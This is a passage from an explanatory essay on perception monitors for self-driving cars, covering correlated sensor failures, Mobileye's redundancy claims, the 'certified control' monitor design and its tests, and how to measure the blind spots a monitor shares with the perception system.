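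*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) explains why Mobileye expects the errors to be nearly independent. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a nonexistent one because particles in the air reflect its light. That difference helps only with some ways of combining the reports. If the car brakes when either system reports an obstacle, lidar can detect what the camera misses, but the car also brakes for every false lidar report. If both must agree, the car ignores those false reports but also fails to brake for objects the camera misses.

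Weast (2020), writing for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, quantifies the benefit of independent failures in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. If two systems each have a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. It is feasible to test each system for 10,000 hours, but not to test a whole car for 100 million.

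The calculation is very sensitive to correlation. For two systems with the same small failure rate *p* and error correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues give

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

With *p* = 1/10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is one in a million and the second is one in 100 million. A correlation far below any measured between the small vision networks would make joint failures about 100 times more frequent than if the failures were independent. Weast himself notes that at one failure per million hours, a fleet of a million cars would have an accident every hour. Counting by the hour is also crude, because two one-second misreadings in the same hour will seldom overlap, but mud can stay on a sensor all day.

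Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between monitor and perception failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about independence in conventional software with extreme safety requirements. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* claims that using separate systems can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. That reduction depends on the systems failing independently, which the smaller amount of data can't establish.

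Mobileye built both kinds of car and released an unedited video of a combined vehicle driving through Jerusalem at night. The company says it believes the design lengthens the time between failures, but a video of a successful drive can't measure how often both systems fail.

Different sensors also share some causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and faults in which bad conditions worsen the effects of a worn or shifted sensor. Littlewood and colleagues make the broader point that using different sensors reduces shared physical failures, but the people who design the processing can still make the same mistake twice. In Tempe, both radar and lidar detected the woman with the bicycle, but Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian from either sensor's data.

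### Certified control

*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, describes a monitor meant to be so simple that it doesn't need to recognise objects. The car's main controller has to justify each action to the monitor with a certificate, which contains the proposed action, sensor readings that the controller selects and, where needed, an interpretation of them. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can't invent them.

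Suppose the controller wants to continue straight ahead in falling snow.

1. The controller uses a complex filter to remove lidar points that it takes for snowflakes.
2. From the remaining points, it selects ones that lie beyond the car's stopping distance and spread across the lane. Each point is evidence that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything.
3. The monitor checks that the points cover the lane with no gap above a set width.
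4. If there is a larger gap, the monitor rejects the certificate and blocks the action.

The monitor can catch a wrongly discarded object without deciding what is snow. If the controller discards the points from a fallen branch as snow, it has no distant points to replace them, and the resulting gap is a reason for alarm. An ordinary plausibility check would miss this error because it can only reject objects that the perception system reports.

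Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when only confetti was in the way and rejected it when the controller had filtered out the cables. The monitor needed 82 lines of code, compared with more than 2,200 for the controller's part of the task. With the gap setting they used, a certificate rules out an obstacle 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. That is enough to rule out a car but, as the researchers point out, not a motorcycle. A finer setting requires more points and a longer check.

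They also built a certificate for lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, a normal lane's width apart, and visible in the signed camera image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several lane-detection failures. It also rejected correct proposals when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the lines. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the researchers consider too slow for a production car.

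Another version uses lidar to check that the lines lie on the ground, because a strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. It correctly rejected a line of tape raised on a platform. However, the monitor must rely on the controller's estimate of where the ground is, so an error in that estimate could cause both the monitor and the controller to go wrong.

*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, extended the lidar certificate to whole scenes in the CARLA simulator. The controller groups the lidar points into objects, and the monitor checks that each group is continuous, moves at one speed and is beyond the distance the car needs to stop. In a test based on the Tempe crash, the monitor called for emergency braking because the bicycle was too close. But the simulated controller had separated the objects correctly, so the test did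 not reproduce the confusion in Uber's software. In the real crash, the woman was partly in the Volvo's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, but the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. A certificate for that lane alone might have failed too late for the car to stop, though perhaps early enough for her to walk clear.

Certified control still relies on the sensors. A signature proves that a reading came from the lidar, but not that the reading is correct, so false reflections from an attacker's laser would carry a valid signature. In a white-out, the controller can't assemble enough distant points, so the monitor blocks the action. The design's main advantage over a second recogniser is that limited sensor range causes an alarm instead of a missed obstacle. The drawback is false alarms, and neither paper gives a false-alarm rate or a recall for ordinary driving.

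### Measuring shared blind spots

Engineers have to test a monitor on the perception system's actual errors to find out how much the two share the same weaknesses. They would run the perception system on labelled recordings that neither component was trained on, collect its errors, and give the monitor the same output that the car would have acted on. They would then report the monitor's recall on those errors and its false-alarm rate on correct output from the same drives.

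Testing the monitor on inserted errors, such as Gilpin's scrambled labels, can't replace testing it on the perception system's own errors. If the monitor and the perception system share all their hard scenes, as in the first row of the table above, a tester who inserts errors into randomly chosen scenes will mostly choose easy ones and measure the monitor's recall at about 99%. The same monitor's recall is 19% on the perception system's own errors, which are concentrated in the hard scenes.

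Separate accuracy figures are not enough either. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' results on shadowed signs give only a minimum recall for each VLM. Finding the actual recall would require counting the signs that both the VLM and the conventional network misread.

Two experiments described earlier, both in simulation, come closer to testing this. One tested the Dallas rules on red lights that a weak detector had missed. The other, by Elhafsi and colleagues, tested a monitor on perception errors, but that monitor never received the car's own labels.

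The test needs far less data than a proof of independence. A hundred errors are enough to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points if they come from unrelated incidents, since 100 frames of one missed pedestrian are closer to a single error. Recall for missed objects needs a separate estimate because they are the hardest errors for a plausibility check to catch. Companies should have enough recorded errors for this. Guajardo and colleagues cite a study that examined nearly 160,000 disengagements (occasions when a self-driving system gave up control or a person took over) and attributed 21% of them directly to perception.

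Engineers would have to repeat the test whenever the perception system changes. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave those that several programs share. If the same happens in cars, each improvement to the perception system will remove the errors the monitor was best at catching, and the monitor's recall on the remaining errors will fall even though the monitor itself has not changed.
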